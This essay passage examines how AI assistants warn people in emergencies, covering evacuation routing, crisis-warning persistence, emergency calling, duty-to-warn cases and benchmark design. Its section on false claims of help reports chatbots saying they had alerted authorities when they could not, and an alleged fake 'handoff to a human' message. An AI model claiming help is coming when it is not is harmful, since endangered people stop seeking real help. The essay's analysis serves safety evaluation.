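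At sign-up, BEACON asks 12 yes-or-no questions about the household, including questions about children, pets, livestock, medical needs and transport. It uses the answers to build a packing checklist. When a user tells the chatbot "I packed my prescribed medicine", BEACON ticks that item off. The chatbot replies in the language the user last wrote in, and the rest of the app switches to it too.

The app takes fire boundaries and evacuation zones from Watch Duty, a non-profit that tracks fires, and combines the user's distance from a fire with a score for fire weather:

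score = 0.213 × G^1.5 × D^0.73 × (1 − M)^5.1 × S

G is the speed of wind gusts, D is how dry the air is, M is soil moisture, and S lowers the score when there is snow. Doubling the gust speed nearly triples the score. BEACON averages the score over squares about 27 kilometres across, so the score describes a district's weather and can't show whether a particular street is about to burn.

The BEACON app looks for the shortest route to a shelter that avoids fires, evacuation zones and reported hazards. The user can add stops, for example to collect a relative. If no route can include the stop, the app offers one without it and tells the user. If it finds no safe route, it tells the user to call 911.

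Kulkarni and colleagues tested BEACON on data from Colorado between July and September 2025, when nine fires each burned more than 1,000 acres. They report that the chatbot recognised the user's language and kept giving useful replies when parts of the system failed, and that routes avoided the mapped fires. In a comparison near one fire, commercial routing services returned paths through areas the team had told them to avoid.

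The paper calls BEACON reliable and effective, but its results are the developers' own observations. It reports no success rates and no tests with evacuees. The results show that the features ran, but not whether anyone would leave sooner or whether a driver on one of these routes would stay ahead of the fire and the traffic. The app treats evacuation zones as places to avoid, and the paper doesn't explain how it routes someone who is already inside one. The team lists live information on shelter space as future work.

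BEACON would have told the woman that no route could include her father's house. That is useful, but she would have refused to leave at that point, and the team didn't test what the chatbot does next.

### When the answer is still no

Some people understand the danger, have a way out and decide to stay. Doctors call the medical version informed refusal. A patient who is able to make the decision may turn down treatment once the doctor has explained what it is for and what could happen without it. An assistant can likewise check that the person knows what they are risking and what they are turning down before it accepts their decision to stay.

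Nobody has established how many times to repeat a warning after that, and chatbots vary widely in how long they persist. In the suicide conversations, Gemini 3.7 Flash was still recommending outside help after an average of 9.94 out of 10 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner.

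Neither extreme is attractive, and the count of refusals doesn't show whether a chatbot keeps asking about the user's safety. The Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation but asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. When the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always brought up outside help again but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's support, which is worrying because the aim is to connect the person with someone who can be there. The tests used the models without the instructions that consumer apps add, so the apps may behave differently. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the right amount of persistence is unknown.

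A sensible rule is to repeat the warning when something has changed, such as the wind or the time left, or when the person hasn't yet responded to it. Otherwise the assistant can say once that its advice stands and describe what should make the person leave immediately. It shouldn't refuse all further help to punish someone for not acting. Someone who has decided to stay home during a flood still needs to know where the high ground is. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026), several of whose authors have worked for Microsoft, argues that chatbots designed to avoid liability by not engaging with people in crisis miss a chance to help them.

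A refusal carries less weight if the person can't think clearly. Carbon monoxide causes confusion, and severe ketoacidosis can too, so "I'm fine, leave me alone" may be a symptom. The assistant could ask the woman with diabetes to say in her own words what might happen if she goes to work. If her answer makes no sense, it should tell her to call an ambulance and get her flatmate. But a clear answer that the assistant dislikes isn't a sign of incompetence, since competent adults often make risky decisions.

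If the man with the boiler refuses to leave, the assistant should keep pressing him because his children are in danger. It could ask him to take them to a neighbour's and call the gas emergency line from there, which would get him out too. The assistant should also keep pressing him if he lives in a block of flats, because the gas may reach people upstairs who don't know he has chosen to take the risk.

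Sometimes the user is the child. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a set of 22 criteria that researchers and clinicians developed for chatbots' conversations with teenagers, covers cases where the teenager fears harm. The chatbot should check for immediate danger and suggest a way to safety that the teenager can manage, allowing for adults who are absent or unsafe, and it shouldn't make the teenager solely responsible for rescuing someone. If a girl's father won't leave a burning street, the chatbot should tell her how to get out and whom to alert about him, without expecting her to persuade him first.

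### What assistants can do themselves

Some assistants can now contact help directly, though fewer than people might expect. According to Apple's instructions, an Apple Watch user can say "Hey Siri, call 911", and an iPhone texts the user's emergency contacts after an emergency call ends. iPhone Life's *Hey, Siri, Call 911* reports that Siri first gives a five-second countdown so the user can cancel. Apple says the watch also calls emergency services on its own if the wearer can't move after a hard fall.

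Alexa doesn't call 911 by default. Amazon's *Urgent Response FAQs* describes a paid service that connects US households to a trained agent, who can request police, firefighters or an ambulance. If the call drops and nobody answers when the agent calls back, the agent asks up to three emergency contacts for permission to send help.

ChatGPT can't call an ambulance, but adults can name a trusted contact. OpenAI announced this feature in May in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The contact has to accept within a week. If software detects a serious concern about suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the conversation before any message goes out. The message gives only the general reason and includes no transcript, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

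| Feature | What sets it off | Main limit in an urgent case |
|---|---|---|
| Siri emergency call | The user asks | The user has to decide to call |
| Apple Watch fall detection | A hard fall, with no movement afterwards | Covers falls, not gas or illness in general |
| Alexa Urgent Response | The user asks | Echo speakers can't use it during a power or internet failure |
| ChatGPT trusted contact | Signs of serious suicide risk | Human review, which OpenAI aims to finish within an hour |

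None of these would have got the man with the boiler out of his house. He hasn't asked for help or fallen, and his danger has nothing to do with suicide. An hour would also be far too long to wait. It is becoming technically easier for an assistant to make calls. TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) reports that Gemini can already phone businesses for people testing the feature on Pixel 11 phones. Deciding when an assistant should call without being asked is harder.

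### Saying that help is coming when it isn't

Chatbots sometimes claim to have called for help when they can't call anyone. *The Emergency Protocol* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) tested 23 models on three emergencies in September 2026, three times each. In all three of its answers to a person who couldn't speak, Llama 4 Maverick claimed to be alerting the authorities. Nova 2 Lite claimed that help was on the way. Nineteen of the models made clear in every answer that they couldn't call anyone. The test was small, and the machine-run site that conducted it used another AI as the judge, so it's a poor guide to how often this happens, but even one such answer could kill someone.

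Falsely claiming to have contacted emergency services is worse than saying nothing because it gives the person a reason to stop looking for help. Someone hiding from an intruder may put down the phone and wait for police who were never called.

People may have good reason to believe such claims if the chatbot has misled them before. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of 19 people and found that a chatbot had misrepresented its sentience or abilities to every one of them. In a lawsuit over the suicide of Zane Shamblin, his parents allege that ChatGPT showed him a "handoff to a human" message that connected him to nobody, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). KTVZ reports that on his last night, ChatGPT talked with him for about four and a half hours before first sending him a suicide hotline number.

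The remedy is partly a matter of software. A model shouldn't write "I've called an ambulance" unless the phone system reports that the call went through, and even then it should distinguish a call that is ringing from one that an operator has answered. *Relic and Gumi* (2026), a paper about a conversational agent, recommends preparing a fallback reply for when the route to help fails, and avoiding any claim that someone has contacted help. A chatbot with no phone connection can write:

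> Call 911 now. I can't call anyone for you. If you can't speak, try texting 911. If the text doesn't go through, call and leave the line open.

### Consent before contacting anyone

The best time to ask a user for permission to contact someone is before an emergency, when the user can choose the contact, see what the message would contain, and consider whether that person is safe to involve. An assistant that picked the contact itself might alert a violent husband that his wife had been asking about shelters. Even a caring relative doesn't need the whole conversation. Anna's flatmate could act on a message that said only, "Please check on Anna now. She may be seriously ill with high ketones."

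A watch's automatic call for someone who can't move is easier to defend because setting up fall detection is a kind of advance consent. A conversational assistant has weaker evidence than a fall sensor, and its user can usually answer. *Relic and Gumi* therefore treats automatic contact with emergency services as something that needs its own justification, review and consent. In its pilot, a sign of an emergency would have triggered messages to the researcher and to a contact the participant had chosen. No such sign occurred, so nobody knows how well this would have worked.

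An adult who understands the danger and refuses help for themselves should normally be able to stop the call. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that OpenAI doesn't automatically refer users who express suicidal intent to the police, out of respect for their privacy. The researchers who studied the 19 people's chats also raise the possibility of letting crisis responders join a flagged conversation. That could help people who never call the number, but a stranger would read what they wrote.

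The case for calling for help without the user's consent is strongest when someone else is in danger and can't act. Suppose an assistant can make calls, puts the chance of carbon monoxide at 30%, and can't persuade a man to move his children to safety. It should tell him that it is calling the gas emergency line, and why. If it called secretly, he couldn't correct a mistake and would have reason to hide the next danger from it, even though secrecy would avoid an argument. Developers should tell users during set-up that the assistant may call for help without their consent.

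### Threats against other people

The danger to others may come from the user, a problem therapists have faced with their patients for decades. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained him briefly and let him go. Nobody warned her, and he killed her two months later.

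In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," the court wrote. Other US states have since adopted different rules, and some allow a warning without requiring one.

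AI developers have policies that look similar but commit them to less. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that the company notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose user information in emergencies involving a risk of death or serious injury (Moon, 2026, *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude*).

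| | *Tarasoff* duty | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Legal duty | The company's own stated practice | Permission the company gives itself |
| Trigger | Serious danger of violence to another person | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Emergency with a risk of death or serious injury |
| Who hears about it | The victim, the police or others, depending on the case | The police | Law enforcement |

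A therapist also knows the patient and can ask another question, whereas a company's reviewer reads a log written by a stranger. The company's task is harder still because so few of its users are planning an attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 100 million users are, and the company reports 90 of them to the police, along with one in every 100,000 of the rest. It would send police to about 1,000 people who were planning nothing, and only about 8% of its reports would be about real danger. This explains why companies want human review and a strict test.

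A strict test for contacting others can also fail. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a person who had been discussing gun violence with ChatGPT. Staff reviewed and banned the account, but the company didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the same person, then 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed an educational assistant and five pupils at her former school before dying by suicide, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

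O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that reviewers in June had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The company had since loosened its criteria for reporting, so that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time, and it would now report the account. After police named the attacker, OpenAI also found that she had used a second account. If the company bans a dangerous person and tells nobody, it may therefore lose its best way of observing that person without making anyone safer.

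British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who recommended calling the police. The province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. Survivors and families have also sued, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37 claims. The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to give the government the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without it, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers missed something obvious. No one can be sure that a report in June would have prevented an attack almost eight months later. An attack that far off is also hard to call "imminent", a word that OpenAI's policy still uses.

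The opposite error seems to have occurred in South Korea. On 24 November 2026, a man in his 40s who disliked Claude's answers threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. He wrote of sending explosives by freight, according to *惊动FBI！* (林 and 杨, 2026). Anthropic reported him to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. They traced him through his IP address and came to his flat on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby. They found no explosives, and he reportedly told them he "was just swearing at it as a joke."

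The police ended their investigation at the scene but are still considering whether he can be charged over something he wrote only to a chatbot. Anthropic couldn't have known that he was joking, and its report looks reasonable given how specific the threat was. But if he had been serious, eight days would have given him plenty of time to carry it out. Moon also mentions an October case in which a US woman faced charges after Anthropic reported her threats against a sheriff's office.

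The Canadian and Korean cases suggest that explicit threats are the easiest thing to report but a poor guide to who is dangerous. In the Korean case, an angry man typed a target and a method, while the reviewers in the Canadian case saw no imminent plan. OpenAI's looser criteria should catch more people like the one in the Canadian case, but also lead to more police visits to people like the angry man.

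Users should know about this before they type. Critics quoted by 林 and 杨 worry that many people confide in a chatbot without realising that a company may review what they write or that investigators may obtain it. An assistant should never promise to keep a secret that its developer might pass to the police, even if the promise would keep a dangerous person talking.

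## Testing whether the warnings work

An assistant could follow every recommendation so far, and the man with the boiler might still go to bed. Developers can only find out whether warnings work by testing them, and most published tests assess what the assistant wrote without checking what people did next. Most also concern medical questions, so applying their lessons to gas leaks and floods is an inference.

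### What to measure at each step

| Step | What to measure | Where the figure can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Danger detected | Share of emergencies the assistant recognises | Test cases with answers from experts |
| Warning given | Share of those in which the reply opens with the right action | The replies, scored on their first sentence |
| Message understood | Share of readers who can say what the danger is and what to do | People who read the reply once and then answer questions |
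| Action taken | Share of people who act, and how many minutes they take | Drills, sensors and follow-up |
| Harm avoided | Injuries and deaths, compared with similar people who got a different warning | Hospital and fire service records |
| False alarms | Needless urgent warnings per user per month | Real use, with follow-up |

The losses at each step compound. Suppose an assistant detects 95% of emergencies and gives a clear warning in 90% of those. Of the people it warns, 85% understand, half of those act in time, and the action works for 90% of those who act. With these invented figures, the assistant protects about 33 of every 100 people in danger. Improving detection to 99% would protect about one more, while raising the share who act from 50% to 60% would protect six or seven more. Most benchmarks, however, measure only detection or the wording of the reply.

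Tests should measure false alarms per user, because a rate per conversation can sound misleadingly low. The detector in the earlier base-rate example wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations, so someone who has 50 harmless conversations a month would get about one false alarm a month. Limiting that to one a year would require a rate of 1 in 600, or about 0.17%.

Harm avoided is the hardest outcome to measure, since nobody can see what would have happened to a particular person without the warning. A developer can't ethically withhold warnings from a control group. It can randomly assign users to one of two good wordings, but serious injuries will probably be too rare to compare for years, so it usually has to compare the share of users who act on each wording instead.

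### Why intentions and model ratings are weak evidence

Asking people what they would do is cheap, and it shows whether they have misread a message. But saying you would leave the house is easier than waking others, finding your shoes and leaving. In the campus alert study, only about one in five people acted at once, and a questionnaire would probably have produced a much higher figure.

Many developers use one language model to grade another's replies, which can work for a narrow question. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, a model sorted free-text advice by how soon it told the person to get care. The model agreed with human coders 82% of the time, about as often as the coders agreed with each other (83%).

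Ratings of overall quality are less trustworthy, because an answer can sound like good medical advice and still leave out the step that has to happen first. *CardioBench* (2026), a benchmark of heart care, includes tasks on managing emergencies. A judge model gave the answers an average of 86.8 out of 100, but they contained only about 35% of the key points.

Test results also depend on the judge's instructions. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tests models on everyday hazards, and sensibly checks for excessive caution on harmless requests as well as missing warnings on dangerous ones. But its judge may pass a reply to a dangerous request if the reply "doesn't contradict the warning", so an assistant that drafted the man's letter and never mentioned the boiler could arguably pass. A judge model also can't observe whether anybody left the house.

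### Drills, simulations and follow-up

A drill comes closer to testing whether people will act on a warning. The maker of a home monitor could ask volunteers to agree to one drill sometime in the next two months, then sound the warning and time how long everyone takes to get outside. If the message is labelled as a drill, the maker learns whether people can find the children and the keys, but not whether they would believe a real warning. An unlabelled drill would also test belief, but a volunteer who is expecting one might ignore a real leak, so the labelled version is safer.

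A drill that compares two wordings of a warning needs about 360 volunteers per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 30% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level.

In a simulation, volunteers act out a scenario with the real assistant, as in the British study of medical chatbots. This reveals failures caused by people leaving out facts or misreading the reply. Developers can also have a model play the user. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) describes mental-health tests in which a simulated user reacts to each reply and every reply counts towards the score. A test like this could show that an assistant drops its warning after 20 messages, but not whether a frightened person would act on the warning.

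Following up with real users is the only one of these methods that studies people in real danger. The assistant could ask in advance for permission to check back a day after any urgent warning, then ask what the person did and what the fire crew or the hospital found. The people who reply won't be typical, partly because anyone who died can't reply. Suppose 1,000 people get a warning, 300 reply, and 240 of those say they acted. That is 80% of the replies, but the true share could be anywhere from 24% to 94%, depending on what the other 700 did. A developer should publish the number who didn't reply along with the 80%.

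### Building the test set

An assistant shouldn't be able to score well by always warning or by never warning. One way to prevent this is to pair each emergency with a harmless case that differs from it as little as possible. In the boiler example, the man's gas flame has turned yellow. In the matching case, he has the same headache and wants the same letter, but his boiler is electric and its yellow warning light is on. An electric boiler burns nothing, so it can't produce carbon monoxide. If the assistant earns a point only when it gets both cases right, one that always warns scores 0% instead of 50%.

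The psychiatric triage study used a fuller version of this design, with 28 groups of four vignettes that describe the same kind of problem at four levels of urgency. Its messages are less realistic because they have a median length of 564 words and contain every fact needed for triage, whereas the man with the boiler mentions his headache in passing.

Some pairs should add reassurance that doesn't lower the risk, such as a normal thyroid test or a flatmate with a stomach bug. Others should leave out the best-known danger sign. In the psychiatric study, chatbots that missed an emergency had often detected that the person was deteriorating badly, but treated waiting a day or two as acceptable because there was no active suicidal intent or violence.

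Testers should often place the danger in a request about something else. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which AI agents carried out patients' administrative requests without first checking for medical danger. In a long conversation, a man being poisoned by carbon monoxide might mention a yellow flame in the third message and a headache in the fortieth. Testers should record how many replies pass before the assistant warns him, because a warning that comes ten replies late is a miss if he has been breathing the gas throughout.

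Experts will disagree about how urgent some cases are. Two clinicians rating the same psychiatric vignette chose the same urgency level only 63% of the time. The chatbots missed 5.5% of the cases the designers labeled emergencies, but 8.1% of the cases that at least three-quarters of clinicians called emergencies. Testers should therefore have several experts rate each case and put the disputed cases in a separate group.

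Developers also need new cases for the final test. In one study, You et al. chose cut-offs that limited needless requests for more information to 10% on one set of cases. On new cases, the same cut-offs produced rates of 15% and 16%.

### How many cases and how many runs

Suppose an assistant catches all 300 emergencies in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a result in 300 independent cases is:

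(1 − p)^300

An AI that misses none of 300 test emergencies could still have a miss rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 emergencies without a miss.

Results from 16 versions of one asthma patient should not be counted as 16 independent cases. The psychiatric study recorded 23 misses in 415 runs. If every run were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would be roughly 4% to 8%. But the runs came from 28 emergency vignettes and 15 chatbots, and allowing for this widens the interval to 1.8%–15.9%. A few runs also gave no usable answer, and counting those as failures raises the miss rate from 5.5% to 6.7%. The higher rate better reflects the risk to users, because someone whose assistant times out gets no warning.

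Repeated runs matter because a model can answer the same message differently each time. If it is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it is right on five tries is:

0.98^5 ≈ 0.90

A model that always fails the same 2% of cases would also score 98%, even if it had to get each case right five times in a row. Its developer can find those cases and fix them. Errors that come and go are harder to find because a single run can miss them. Rewording a case also helps reveal them. In one experiment by You and colleagues, resending an identical request changed one or two of 135 decisions, while rewording the question changed 15 to 17.

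*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four similar questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got every variant right on every run in only 85.8% of families. They could solve all the families if allowed several attempts, so they had the ability but didn't use it reliably. Some of the smaller, faster models had far wider gaps, which matters for home monitors that run on such models.

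The questions don't describe emergencies, and the team kept only those that at least one model had failed, so the 85.8% figure doesn't predict how often an assistant would catch a gas leak. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an assistant that accepts a photo of a boiler flame needs separate tests with photos.

A test with equal numbers of emergencies and harmless conversations also misleads, because it overstates how often warnings are right. Given 100 of each, the detector from the base-rate example would flag 95 emergencies and 2 harmless conversations, so 98% of its warnings would be right. In real use, where 1 conversation in 1,000 is an emergency, only 4.5% would be. Developers should take the miss rate and false-alarm rate from the test, then calculate the predictive value using those rates and how common emergencies are in real use.

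### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote a scoring guide for each. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations physicians had listed, according to *Medmarks* (2026), and others came from physicians' attempts to make models fail and from common health searches. Emergency referrals are one of HealthBench's seven themes. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that both failing to escalate and escalating needlessly count as errors.

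In September 2026, You and colleagues tested five models on 453 conversations from this theme for which physicians had settled on one category. The set contained 139 emergencies, 134 non-emergencies and 180 conditional cases, in which the need for emergency care depends on something the user hasn't said. The models gave a probability for each category instead of writing a reply, with their reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. Jev is a specialised model that only makes decisions of this kind. The overall score averages performance across the three categories, and 1 is perfect.

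| Model | Overall score | Conditional cases recognised | Non-emergencies sent to emergency care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 0.81 | 76% | 3 of 134 |
| Jev | 0.79 | 86% | 0 of 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 79% | 1 of 134 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.72 | 70% | 0 of 134 |
| GPT Luna | 0.70 | 62% | 6 of 134 |

Finding no needless referrals in 134 cases is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of about 2.2%, slightly higher than the rate that gave the earlier detector a predictive value of 4.5%. The conditional results may be a little harsh, because You and colleagues defined these cases as ones where the model should seek the missing facts first, while HealthBench also accepts a reply that explains what would make the situation an emergency.

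The same team used cases from CARE-Bench, the benchmark in which patients reveal their symptoms in stages. Jev and DeepSeek Flash each recognised 22 of 26 urgent cases, but only 3 of the 37 that required more information. When the researchers asked Jev separately whether it had enough information, it correctly answered no in 36 of the 37, but it also answered no in over half of the cases where it had enough. A developer who tested only one of these formats could conclude that Jev hardly ever requests more information or that it does so far too often.

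OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra gives scores for HealthBench as a whole. On HealthBench Consensus, a subset that tests critical behaviours such as emergency referral, Astra scored 95.5 out of 100, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and about the same as GPT-5.5. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching the point where differences between the best models are mostly noise, and recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, on which Astra scored 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. But its 525 cases are clinicians' professional queries (*InclusionMed*, 2026), so it is a poor test of how an assistant warns the public.

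Scoring guides like these also favour long replies, which have more chances to include something that earns a point. OpenAI now corrects for this on HealthBench by adding about 3 points for every 500 characters below 2,000, so a reply as short as the rewritten boiler warning would gain about 10. But a good warning waits until later to mention the symptoms and the engineer, and the reply could easily lose more than 10 points for leaving them out.

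### Languages and speech

Benchmarks written in tidy English are a poor guide to how people write when they need help. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a September 2025 visit to a 911 centre in Ohio that had begun translating emergency text messages automatically. The software company advertised 55 languages. Two people who work with immigrant crime victims tried the system in their own languages, Arabic and Nepali, and both had problems.

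For Arabic, the system was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most local Nepali speakers text in the Latin alphabet. One tester wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. A test set written by a professional translator in correct Arabic and Nepali could have missed both problems.

The centre's staff had received no evaluation data from the supplier. The company's representative said the aim was to respond faster to people with limited English, but nobody was measuring whether responses were faster. People who texted weren't told that software was translating, and they couldn't correct mistakes because they couldn't see the translation or which language the system had detected. Court and colleagues suggest that "perhaps 911 isn't the best call service to pilot automatic translation."

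The evidence is a single demonstration with no error rates, but it still shows why each language needs separate results. The centre used interpreters for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024. Even if every interpreted call had gone wrong, the overall success rate could still have been 99.4%.

Speech also needs its own test. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs across Text and Audio Modalities for Accessible Disaster Assistance*, Gupta, Mansoor and Purohit (2026) asked three open-weight models the same questions in writing and as recordings. They based 40 prompts on real US emergency alerts and wrote them for four kinds of user: a pregnant woman, a mother with a toddler, someone hard of hearing and an older person with dementia.

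The spoken questions often got vaguer answers than the written ones. When asked in writing about a dust advisory, Audio Flamingo 3 told the person with dementia to stay indoors, close the windows and wear a mask if they had to go out. When asked aloud, it answered that "the elderly individual should follow safety protocols" and possibly consult a healthcare provider. It seems to have described the recording instead of answering the speaker.

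The models scored from 0.28 to 0.43 on a measure of how closely the spoken answers matched the facts and wording of the written ones, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores are hard to interpret because two good answers in different words would score low, and two identical wrong answers would score 1. Gupta and colleagues call their findings indicative because the evaluation was small. One person also recorded all the questions. None of the prompts came from a user without special needs, so the study can't show that the models serve vulnerable people worse than others. But the dust example alone is enough reason to test a home speaker by talking to it.

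### Deciding whether to release

A good average shouldn't excuse a dangerous failure. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores emergency advice from 1, for missing an obvious emergency, to 5, for advice that is prompt, prominent and unambiguous. It also has a separate flag for critical safety errors, which high scores elsewhere can't cancel. Release criteria could work in the same way. The numbers below are suggestions, not established standards:

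1. The assistant misses none of at least 300 independent, clear-cut emergencies for each kind of danger it covers.
2. It gets both halves of nearly every matched pair right on all five runs, and a person reviews each failure.
3. Its false-alarm rate in ordinary conversations is low enough for about one false urgent warning per user per year. At 50 conversations a month, showing this takes about 1,800 harmless conversations without a false alarm.
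4. Each language, and speech, passes separately. Otherwise the product tells users that it can't be relied on for warnings in that form.
5. It never claims to have called for help when it hasn't, or gives an all-clear without checking.
6. Volunteers in a drill act at least as fast as they did with the previous version.

If an assistant fails, its developer should fix the cause and retest the assistant on new cases, because it may pass the old ones only because it has learned them. The test should also use the product with its real settings. OpenAI had to revise Astra's HealthBench scores in September 2026 after discovering that it had misconfigured the evaluation.

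### Monitoring after release

Court and colleagues recommend continually evaluating a system on the messages it actually receives, publishing the scores, and involving community groups who know which errors matter. Companies already monitor some of this. OpenAI reported in June that the share of ChatGPT's health replies with a possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. That figure doesn't measure what people did after reading the replies.

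Missed emergencies are hard to find by reading conversations at random. The detector in the base-rate example missed 5 emergencies among about 98,000 conversations that it didn't flag, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 20,000 on average to find one. Reviewers can find misses more efficiently by reading conversations that fell just short of the warning threshold and by looking for users who come back and mention an ambulance or a hospital stay. Developers should also rerun the whole test set whenever they change the model or its instructions.

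A rise in the number of people who mute warnings, or who take longer to act on them, suggests that the assistant warns too much. A large share of false alarms does not suggest this, because a low threshold is expected to produce them. With a 2% threshold, about 2% of the warnings that only just qualified should turn out to be real. If the share is well under 2%, the assistant is warning too readily. If more than 2% of conversations just below the threshold turn out to be emergencies, it is warning too little. Each check needs many hundreds of cases with known outcomes. An assistant can fail both checks at once, for example by warning too often about chest pain and too rarely about gas leaks.

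A very high rate of correct warnings is also a bad sign. If nearly every warning about carbon monoxide proves correct, the assistant is probably waiting for proof before it warns people, and so failing to warn some who are in danger.
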